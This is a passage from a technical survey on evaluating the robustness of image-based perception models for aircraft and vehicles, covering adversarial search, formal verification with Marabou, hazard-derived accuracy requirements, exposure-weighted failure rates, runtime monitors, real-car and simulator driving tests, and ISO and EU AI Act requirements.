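Theau and Ducoffe compared GeoRobust with random search and with APGD, a standard gradient attack. The standard solver has no usable gradient, so they gave APGD a differentiable replacement. GeoRobust produced the lowest survival rate for every range of roll, and reduced survival to nearly 0% under the widest ranges of roll and contrast. APGD did no better than random search, which is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' results for classifiers. When contrast varied too, APGD did worse than random search.

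With roll limited to 10° and contrast to 0.7–1.4, APGD's median error levelled off at about 500 m. GeoRobust's median passed 1,000 m within two seconds of computing time per image, so at least half the images exceeded the limit somewhere in these fairly ordinary ranges. An evaluator who relied only on APGD would have thought the system much safer than it was.

The replacement solver may explain part of APGD's poor result. On the detector's corners, the replacement solver's median error was close to the standard solver's (238 m against 201 m), but its mean relative error reached 58.6% because some estimates were very poor. Theau and Ducoffe attribute APGD's weakness to the shape of the error function, not to the solver. The success of simple random search makes this plausible but doesn't rule out that the solver contributed.

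They also calculated the roll range at which fewer than 10% of images survived. It was about 15° when the aircraft was less than 2,600 m from the runway and about 30° at medium and long range. An evaluator setting a safety limit would instead want the angle at which the first few images fail, since more than 90% have already failed at these angles.

APGD usually found no such angle up to 45°, the largest roll tested in this experiment. Theau and Ducoffe call the region beyond 45° a zone of guaranteed robustness, but a failed search does not prove that a model is robust. GeoRobust found failures at much smaller angles.

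#### When the search is sure to find the worst case

The convergence result says that the largest error found will approach the true maximum as the number of iterations grows without limit. It depends on three conditions:

- The same detection remains the system's first choice throughout the range.
- The corner positions change at a limited rate as the image changes.
- The corners never fall into an arrangement for which the geometric solver becomes unstable.

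The paper also states the result for a system that already stays within the error limit, but the search is supposed to determine whether a system does so.

The study's scoring of missed runways can violate these conditions. If the detector misses the runway or finds fewer than four corners, the error counts as 5,000 m. A tiny rotation can then make the error jump from 300 m to 5,000 m, so no finite $L$ applies. The search still found such failures, but the stated proof does not cover them.

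The 5,000 m penalty also combines two different failures. A system that finds no runway can report that it has no position, whereas one that places the aircraft 1,200 m from where it is may give no warning. At 2,600 m, an error of 1,000 m is 38% of the distance, so the short-range results may include many missed runways, but an evaluator would need to count missed runways and wrong positions separately to find out.

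### Proving a range

Formal verification can rule out failures across a whole range of perturbations, including settings nobody tested. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied it to an Airbus prototype that sorts pictures into aircraft, vehicles, people and "no object". The network has about 8,000 neurons and uses greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels. It correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%).

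They checked whether any change within a given range could alter the network's answer for each correctly classified image. Noise could change each pixel separately by up to $\varepsilon$, while a brightness change added the same amount, between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, to every pixel. They represented brightness with one extra network input that feeds equally into all the pixels. The program Marabou then analysed the network's equations for all permitted inputs at once. It either proved that no permitted input changes the answer, produced one that does, or ran out of time.

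They checked 29 combinations of noise and brightness ranges for each image, but did not have to run Marabou on all of them. A proof for noise up to 0.10 also covers noise up to 0.05, and a counterexample within the smaller range is also one within the larger range. By working along the boundary between the proved and disproved combinations, they deduced 59% of the results. This shortcut depends on the larger range containing the smaller one, so it wouldn't work for the cells of an ordinary map, where accuracy can rise as severity increases.

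Marabou could run for up to 6.25 hours on each question and 80 hours in total on each image. The analysis finished for 1,097 images.

| Permitted change (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to ±0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to ±0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise up to ±0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to ±0.10 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
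| Noise up to ±0.05 and brightness up to ±0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |

These counts give both a lower and an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, whereas a grid of test points gives only an upper limit. For brightness changes up to ±0.5, at least 958 of the 1,342 test images (71.4%) are classified correctly at every setting. At most 1,006 (75.0%) can be, because the model misclassified 197 before any perturbation and another 139 have counterexamples. For noise up to ±0.05, the limits are much further apart, at 17.5% and 61.1%, because Marabou left so many images undecided.

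Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness, but the brightness range has one adjustable quantity and the noise range has 1,024, one for each pixel. The proof has to cover every possible noise pattern, including those that only an attacker would choose. The classifier may still be accurate under the random noise of a real sensor, and an evaluator could check this by ordinary sampling.

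A proof also covers the perturbation only as the equations describe it. The brightness formula adds the same amount everywhere, but a real camera cannot record anything brighter than pure white. Each proof is about a single image, so it does not directly cover new images of aircraft. Elboher and colleagues hope to verify larger networks with higher-resolution images, but name limited scalability as a significant obstacle. They also plan to use a version of Marabou that produces proofs other software can check.

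### Mixing proved, sampled and predicted results on one map

When an evaluator shows results from several of these methods together, the same colour can stand for very different kinds of evidence.

| Result | What it supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved range | No setting in the range changes the answer for this image | Other images fail, or the real perturbation differs from the equations |
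| Sampled cell | The model has roughly this accuracy at this setting | Chance errors, or failures between test points |
| Predicted cell | Tests at other settings suggest this accuracy | An interaction that those tests did not contain |
| Failure found by a search | At least one input fails here | The failure may be very rare |

A map should mark predicted cells, for instance with hatching, and give the number of images tested for each sampled cell. A proof covers every setting in a range, whereas average accuracy is measured at one setting, so proof results need a separate map showing the share of images with a proof, a counterexample or no decision.

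The distinction between measured and predicted cells matters most near the required level. Suppose the requirement is 0.80 and two neighbouring cells both show 0.85. The evaluator measured one of them on 1,000 images, so its 95% interval is about 0.83 to 0.87. The other is a prediction for three strong perturbations. If it is too high by as much as the worst block error in TestifAI's tests, the true accuracy is about 0.74. Running the same 1,000 images at that setting would take one second on the hardware imagined above, so the evaluator should measure the cell before relying on it.

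## Deciding where a model may be used

After measuring the relevant cells of the perturbation map, the evaluator sets the required level of performance, finds the regions where the model falls below it, and estimates how often those conditions occur. The evaluator only then decides whether to accept the model, restrict the conditions under which it may be used, retrain it or reject it.

### Setting the required level from the hazard

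A requirement such as "at least 0.80 in every cell" needs a reason. One way to find it is to start from the amount of harm that people will tolerate. Suppose a system has to recognise $d$ objects per hour, a share $q$ of its misses leads to an accident, and at most $H$ accidents per hour are tolerable. The chance of missing an object can then be at most

$$\frac{H}{d\,q}$$

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot passes 20 stop signs an hour, one in every 100 missed signs leads to a collision, and the operator tolerates one such collision in 10,000 hours. The robot may miss at most $0.0001/(20\times0.01)=0.0005$ of the signs, or one in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 6,000 independent encounters without a miss.

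This limit applies to encounters with a sign, whereas $r(\theta)$ is measured per image, and the robot photographs each sign many times. A model that gets 93% of images right might recognise nearly every sign if its errors are scattered, or miss 7% of the signs if all the images of a sign tend to fail together.

The hazard also determines how far away the model has to work. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from NIST, calculates the distance a car needs to stop at a stop sign. With speed $s$ in km/h, reaction time $t$ in seconds and a friction coefficient $f$ for the road's grip, the distance in metres is

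$$D=\frac{s\,t}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

At 30 miles per hour (48.29 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.84 m to stop on dry asphalt ($f=0.75$) and 50.72 m on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$). Rain nearly doubles the distance at which the detector has to recognise the sign, and also makes the sign harder to see. One required level at one distance can't account for both effects, so wet and dry cells need separate requirements.

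The NIST researchers used a dry-road distance of 25.55 m even in their rainy simulations, which made those tests easier than they should have been for the hazard. They based their other criterion, a mean confidence of at least 0.75 across five detectors, on common practice rather than on the hazard.

### Weighting failures by exposure

Exposure affects the choice between models A and B from the 3 by 3 grid of blur and darkness. Model A scores 0.85 in all nine cells. Model B scores 0.93 in eight cells and 0.21 under strong blur in deep darkness. If the required score is 0.80, only model B has a failure region.

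The expected failure rate is one minus the exposure-weighted mean, with $w_i$ again the share of use in each cell:

$$F=\sum_i w_i\,\big(1-r(\theta_i)\big)$$

Model A's rate is 0.15 whatever the weights are. For model B, let $w$ be the share of use in the bad cell, with the other eight cells sharing the rest evenly. Then

$$F_B=0.07\,(1-w)+0.79\,w=0.07+0.72\,w$$

Subtracting these rates from 1 gives the average accuracy in use.

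| Share of use in the bad cell | Model A | Model B | Share of B's failures in that cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.923 | 10% |
| One ninth | 0.85 | 0.850 | 59% |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.786 | 74% |

The models tie at one ninth because that is the weight a plain mean, like a severe-failure rate, gives to each of nine cells.

An operator can estimate the weights from weather records, the logs of an existing fleet, or a trial in which the camera records but controls nothing. Multiplying the separate frequencies of two conditions is risky because the conditions may not be independent. Cameras often use a slower shutter in the dark, for example, so darkness and blur tend to coincide. If 10% of images are very dark and 10% are strongly blurred, multiplying puts 1% of use in the bad cell, but the true share could be as high as 10%. At 10%, model B's average would be 0.858, barely above model A's.

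To compare the averages, the operator only needs to know whether the bad cell accounts for more or less than 11% of use, not its exact weight. An estimate of "between 0.5% and 3%" is enough, but if the estimate is "between 5% and 20%", the operator needs more data.

### Failures concentrated in one condition

If 1% of use falls in the bad cell, model B makes about half as many errors as model A, but it may still be more dangerous. Suppose an accident happens only if the model misses an object in five images in a row, and that errors on successive images are independent. In the bad cell, model B misses all five with probability $0.79^5$, or about 31%. Averaged over all use, the probability is about 0.3%. For model A it is $0.15^5$, or less than 0.01%, so model B is about 40 times as likely to miss the object in all five images.

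Errors on successive images are rarely independent, so both figures are probably too low. The comparison still shows why the average can mislead. A system can often recover from an error on one image because it usually gets the next one right, but it cannot do this in a condition where it gets most images wrong.

Failures may also do more harm in some conditions than in others. The evaluator can include this by multiplying each cell's term by the average harm $h_i$ of a failure there:

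$$\text{Expected harm}=\sum_i w_i\,h_i\,\big(1-r(\theta_i)\big)$$

If the bad cell accounts for 1% of use, model A causes less expected harm when a failure in that cell is more than about 12 times as harmful as one elsewhere. A failure could well be that much more harmful when a person is walking on an unlit road, where a driver also has little time to react.

Even a low expected harm can be unacceptable if the same people bear most of it. Someone who crosses that unlit road every night gains nothing from the model's accuracy in daylight. A minimum requirement for each hazardous condition protects that person. The evaluator can then use the weighted average to choose among the models that meet all of these requirements.

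### Accepting or restricting the model

Applying the requirement cell by cell gives different decisions for the two models.

| Required accuracy in every permitted cell | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Accept | Exclude the dark, blurred cell, or retrain |
| 0.90 | Retrain or reject | Exclude the dark, blurred cell, or retrain |
| 0.95 | Retrain or reject | Retrain or reject |

Excluding the cell narrows the operational design domain. If the system can always detect strong blur in deep darkness and avoid operating there, model B's average rises to 0.93, which beats model A whatever the cell's original share was. The system also needs a safe way to avoid the condition, such as slowing down before it gets dark, because a car can't safely stop operating in the middle of a bend.

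Detection is rarely perfect. If a monitor catches a share $c$ of the images in the bad cell, and never raises a false alarm, model B's accuracy on the images it still handles is

$$\frac{0.93\,(1-w)+0.21\,w\,(1-c)}{(1-w)+w\,(1-c)}$$

If 20% of use falls in the bad cell, a monitor that catches 90% of those dark, blurred images gives a score of 0.912. A monitor that catches half of them gives 0.85, the same as model A without a monitor. The model still fails on 79% of the dark, blurred images that the monitor misses, so a person who appears only in such images is protected only as well as the monitor works on them.

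If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of the images in the good cells, the system loses another 4% of its use, and these false alarms may tempt operators to switch the monitor off.

Many monitors flag images unlike the training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a model can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions. They also warn against using a network's confidence scores unchanged, because a network can be wrong with high confidence.

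Comparing several models does not solve the problem either. In one of NIST's tests with a real car, a person partly blocked a stop sign as the car approached at 25 miles per hour. At the stopping distance of 19 m, all five detectors missed the sign. They agreed almost perfectly, so a monitor that checked only for disagreement would not have raised an alarm. Their mean confidence did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 m away.

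A restriction is easier to enforce if it depends on something other than the camera. A clock and a light sensor can prevent model B from being used in the dark without any need to assess the image. Likewise, an aircraft's instruments can measure its roll angle, so a roll limit for a system like the one in the Airbus runway-landing study would not depend on its camera. But such restrictions are cruder. If a third of the robot's work takes place in deep darkness and only 1% in darkness with strong blur, a rule based on light alone excludes a third of the work to avoid that 1%.

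### Whether image errors predict driving failures

The calculations so far treat each image the model gets wrong as a failure, but an operator cares about what the whole system does. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared model errors with system behavior in a full-size Volkswagen Passat. The researchers used 72 perturbations of camera images and of data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In one set-up, a neural network steered the car directly from camera images. In the other, software detected obstacles in the LiDAR data and planned a path around them.

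The first test applied the perturbations to a 128-second recording and measured how much the outputs changed. The second test perturbed the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings. Some perturbations took too long to compute and were left out of the drives.

The table gives five of the camera results. The study reports steering changes as mean squared errors over all five severities. These errors are easier to picture when their square roots are converted to degrees of steering-wheel rotation.

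| Perturbation | Steering change on the recording | Drive at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 51° | Completed |
| Added edge lines | 46° | Completed |
| Glass blur | 27° | Steered too far |
| Pixelation | 18° | Steered too far after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 18° | Collided after 96% of the route |

Glass blur also caused failures at the next two severities. Of these perturbations, the two harmless ones changed the recording the most.

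The model's steering doesn't change the images in a recording. On the road, a steering error moves the car, which changes the next image, and the errors can build up. Location also matters. Failures with the camera system clustered at five spots, three of them in the middle of the route. The same steering error may do little on a straight road but put the car into a parked vehicle on a bend, and a map over blur widths does not include the shape of the road.

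The LiDAR results were similar. Randomly removing points reduced the system's normal detections by 26% on average, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. Adding noise only to the points on vehicles reduced detections by 6%, yet the car collided at all three severities. The researchers saw vehicles disappear from the system's view for a few frames and then return, which probably kept the planner from settling on a path. Such short gaps barely change an average over frames.

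Across all the settings, the camera model's error on the recording had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road. None of the five settings with the largest errors on the recording were among the five with the highest failure rates. This lack of overlap is limited evidence because the study lists only one outcome for each setting. More than 30 camera settings therefore tied at a failure rate of 1, and the top five depend on how the researchers broke the ties. The ties also limit the correlation to about 0.87, even for an error measure that perfectly separates passes from failures.

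Errors on recorded images predicted failures on the road fairly well at the extremes. The six road-tested camera perturbations with the largest average errors all caused failures, while only two of the 19 with the smallest errors did. A very large effect on recorded images is therefore good evidence of danger, but a small one does not prove that the system is safe, and effects in the middle are weak evidence either way.

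The test procedure could also have missed failures, because the researchers saved driving time by starting at the highest severity and trying milder ones only after a failure. This would miss a perturbation that does more harm when mild, as glass blur did in VLM-RobustBench. The tests also covered only one street, one car and one low speed, which is a narrow basis for general claims.

### Results from two simulators

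In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 perturbations at five intensities. They scored one model, which labelled every pixel of a street scene, by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Separate driving models controlled steering and speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each driving model made 50 drives per perturbation, one on each of ten roads at each of the five intensities.

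| Perturbation | Overlap score (clean: 0.66) | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Snow barely affected the labelling model but sent the Udacity car off the road in 35 of its 50 drives. Impulse noise ruined the labels but hardly affected the driving.

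These numbers show that robustness in one component is poor evidence of robustness in another. A developer who finds that a car's pedestrian detector works in snow cannot assume that its lane-keeping will too. The labelling and driving models are different networks, so the numbers don't measure whether a model's own image errors predict its driving.

The two simulators also gave different results. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from how the simulated cars move, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler calculation. The driving models were also trained separately in each simulator. An evaluator who used only Donkey Car would have accepted the models' performance in snow and worried about contrast, while one who used only Udacity would have reached the opposite conclusions.

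### Retraining and testing again

Retraining is worth trying when a failure region covers conditions in which the operator has to use the model. In the Passat study, the researchers trained the steering network further on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. They drove both versions three times in each of four real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, strong sunlight and raindrops. The original network completed one of its 12 drives, and the retrained one all 12. In normal conditions, both completed every drive.

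This is encouraging, especially since simple filters often don't look much like real rain or mud. But the researchers trained and tested the network on the same street. The seasons and parked cars were different, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The simulator results of Lambertenghi and colleagues were more mixed. Retraining raised the share of successful drives from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. Those are large gains, but a car that fails in 43% of foggy drives should not be on the road. Steering also became less smooth. In normal conditions, a measure of side-to-side movement rose from 2.32% to 5.20% of the lane width, although the model completed more of the drives.

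A retrained model needs a new map covering every cell, including those the old model passed. If retraining raised model B's score from 0.21 to 0.85 in the dark, blurred cell but lowered it to 0.78 in normal light, the failure region would have moved to the conditions in which the system operates most of the time.

### Glare, fog and altered signs together

NIST's simulations show how much combinations of conditions can matter when restricting where a model may be used. NIST first ran 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. It then ran 1,056 more with harsher weather and further obstacles, including stop signs with altered colour, contrast and texture. These are the mean confidences of the five detectors at the stopping distance in three of the later scenarios.

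| Scenario | Mean confidence (required: 0.75) |
|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather, high sun | 0.40 |
| Altered sign, clear weather, sun ahead and very low | 0.40 |
| Altered sign, 71% fog, low sun | 0.02 |

Fog with low sun removed almost all of the remaining confidence, while the glare scenario made no difference at this distance. However, the glare scenario puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, a value the study uses elsewhere for night, so it may be a better test of dusk than of glare.

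The three figures also can't establish an interaction, because none of them is for an unaltered sign in the same fog and low sun. Those conditions alone might explain the failure.

Measuring confidence at only one distance can also be misleading. In clear weather, confidence in the altered sign was about 0.65 at distances beyond 34 m, fell to 0.15 at 31.55 m, and recovered to 0.40 by the stopping distance. In a slower drive with the real car, at up to 10 miles per hour, confidence stayed high from about 28 m to 12 m, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m. It recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 m, but a controller might have released the brakes during the drop. The NIST researchers therefore want confidence to stay above the required level after first reaching it, which is a stricter test than checking a single distance.

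An operator can rule out driving in fog or low sun, but not driving past a vandalised sign, because nobody knows about the sign until the car arrives. To handle such failures, the operator needs a better detector or another source of information, such as a map of known stop signs, though the map will not include temporary signs at roadworks.

### Estimating accuracy after release

Conditions in deployment can differ from those in the tests, and the images a deployed model receives have no labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that uses the model's confidence in each prediction to estimate accuracy without labels.

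Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Li and colleagues first correct the confidence on a labelled validation set. They adjust it separately for each predicted class until the average confidence for that class matches its accuracy. A single correction for all classes can be right on average while remaining too high for common classes and too low for rare ones. With $M$ new, unlabelled images and corrected confidences $\hat q_j$, the estimated accuracy is

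$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat q_j$$

If the corrected confidence averages 0.81 over a week of images, the tool estimates that the model got 81% of them right. The final version combines three such methods.

Li and colleagues tested a method for estimating a model's accuracy on three classification tasks with 197 kinds of change, 190 of them synthetic and seven from collections of skin photographs taken elsewhere. Its estimates were off by an average of 3.09 percentage points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. The combination of methods varied between tasks. If the researchers chose it after seeing the test results, the improvement on a new task may be smaller.

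Estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases of a class that the model finds, were much worse. They were off by an average of 15.84 points, although this too improved on the previous 19.37. Safety requirements often concern missed cases, so a good estimate of overall accuracy may not be enough.

A single accuracy estimate for all images would also be unlikely to reveal model B's failure region. If the dark, blurred cell grew from 0% to 1% of use, true accuracy would fall from 0.93 to 0.923. This drop of 0.7 percentage points is much smaller than the estimate's typical error. The operator should therefore group the images by measured conditions and estimate accuracy for each group.

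Even then, the estimate depends on the correction still being valid. If model B were just as confident in the dark as in daylight, the tool would report high accuracy in the cell where the model fails. Li and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee such an estimate without assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. They designed the tool for changes such as a new scanner or hospital, where the relation between confidence and correctness usually stays the same.

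They recommend a manual review or new labels when estimated performance falls below the required level, when different confidence measures disagree strongly, or when the mix of predicted classes moves far from that of the validation set. For a known failure region, it seems wise to label a small sample regularly without waiting for one of these signs.

### Standards and law

The ISO/IEC 24029 series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that surveys assessment methods and statistical metrics. Evaluators can choose among the metrics, none of which is compulsory.

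The second part, by ISO (2023), is a published standard on formal methods. It covers proofs over a stated range of inputs, like those for the Airbus taxiing classifier, with the same three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or no decision. ISO intends it to complement statistical testing.

The third part comes closest to the procedure described here. In the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, ISO (2025) requires developers to do the following:

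- Specify the perturbations that the system should withstand, starting from its intended domain.
- Set thresholds and justify them.
- Test each part of the domain against its own threshold.
- Test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations.
- Regularly collect data in service and check them against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

A developer could not meet the third requirement with one average over the whole domain. The draft therefore asks for evidence across operating conditions, although a table of results by region would satisfy this as well as a full map. The draft also lets developers who set no threshold at the start set one during development, based on the system's baseline performance. This loophole makes it easier to choose a level that the model already reaches. In June 2026, ISO still listed the document as a draft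 on which voting had closed, so companies could not yet claim to meet it as a standard.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate, such as a pedestrian detector that fails in fog. ISO (2022) describes it as an argument framework with guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk. It covers the risk that remains after testing, the decision to release a vehicle and the problems to watch for in operation. Addressing these requires evidence about scenarios and their risks, which a general robustness score does not supply. The 2022 edition is in force, and by July 2026 ISO had a working draft of a revision.

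The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. Under this guidance, companies seeking approval for such systems should define the conditions in which the model will operate, called its operational design domain, and verify that the trained model is stable across all of them.

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and to state in the instructions its accuracy and the metrics they used. The article does not prescribe a metric or a range of conditions to test. It also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle and aviation laws.
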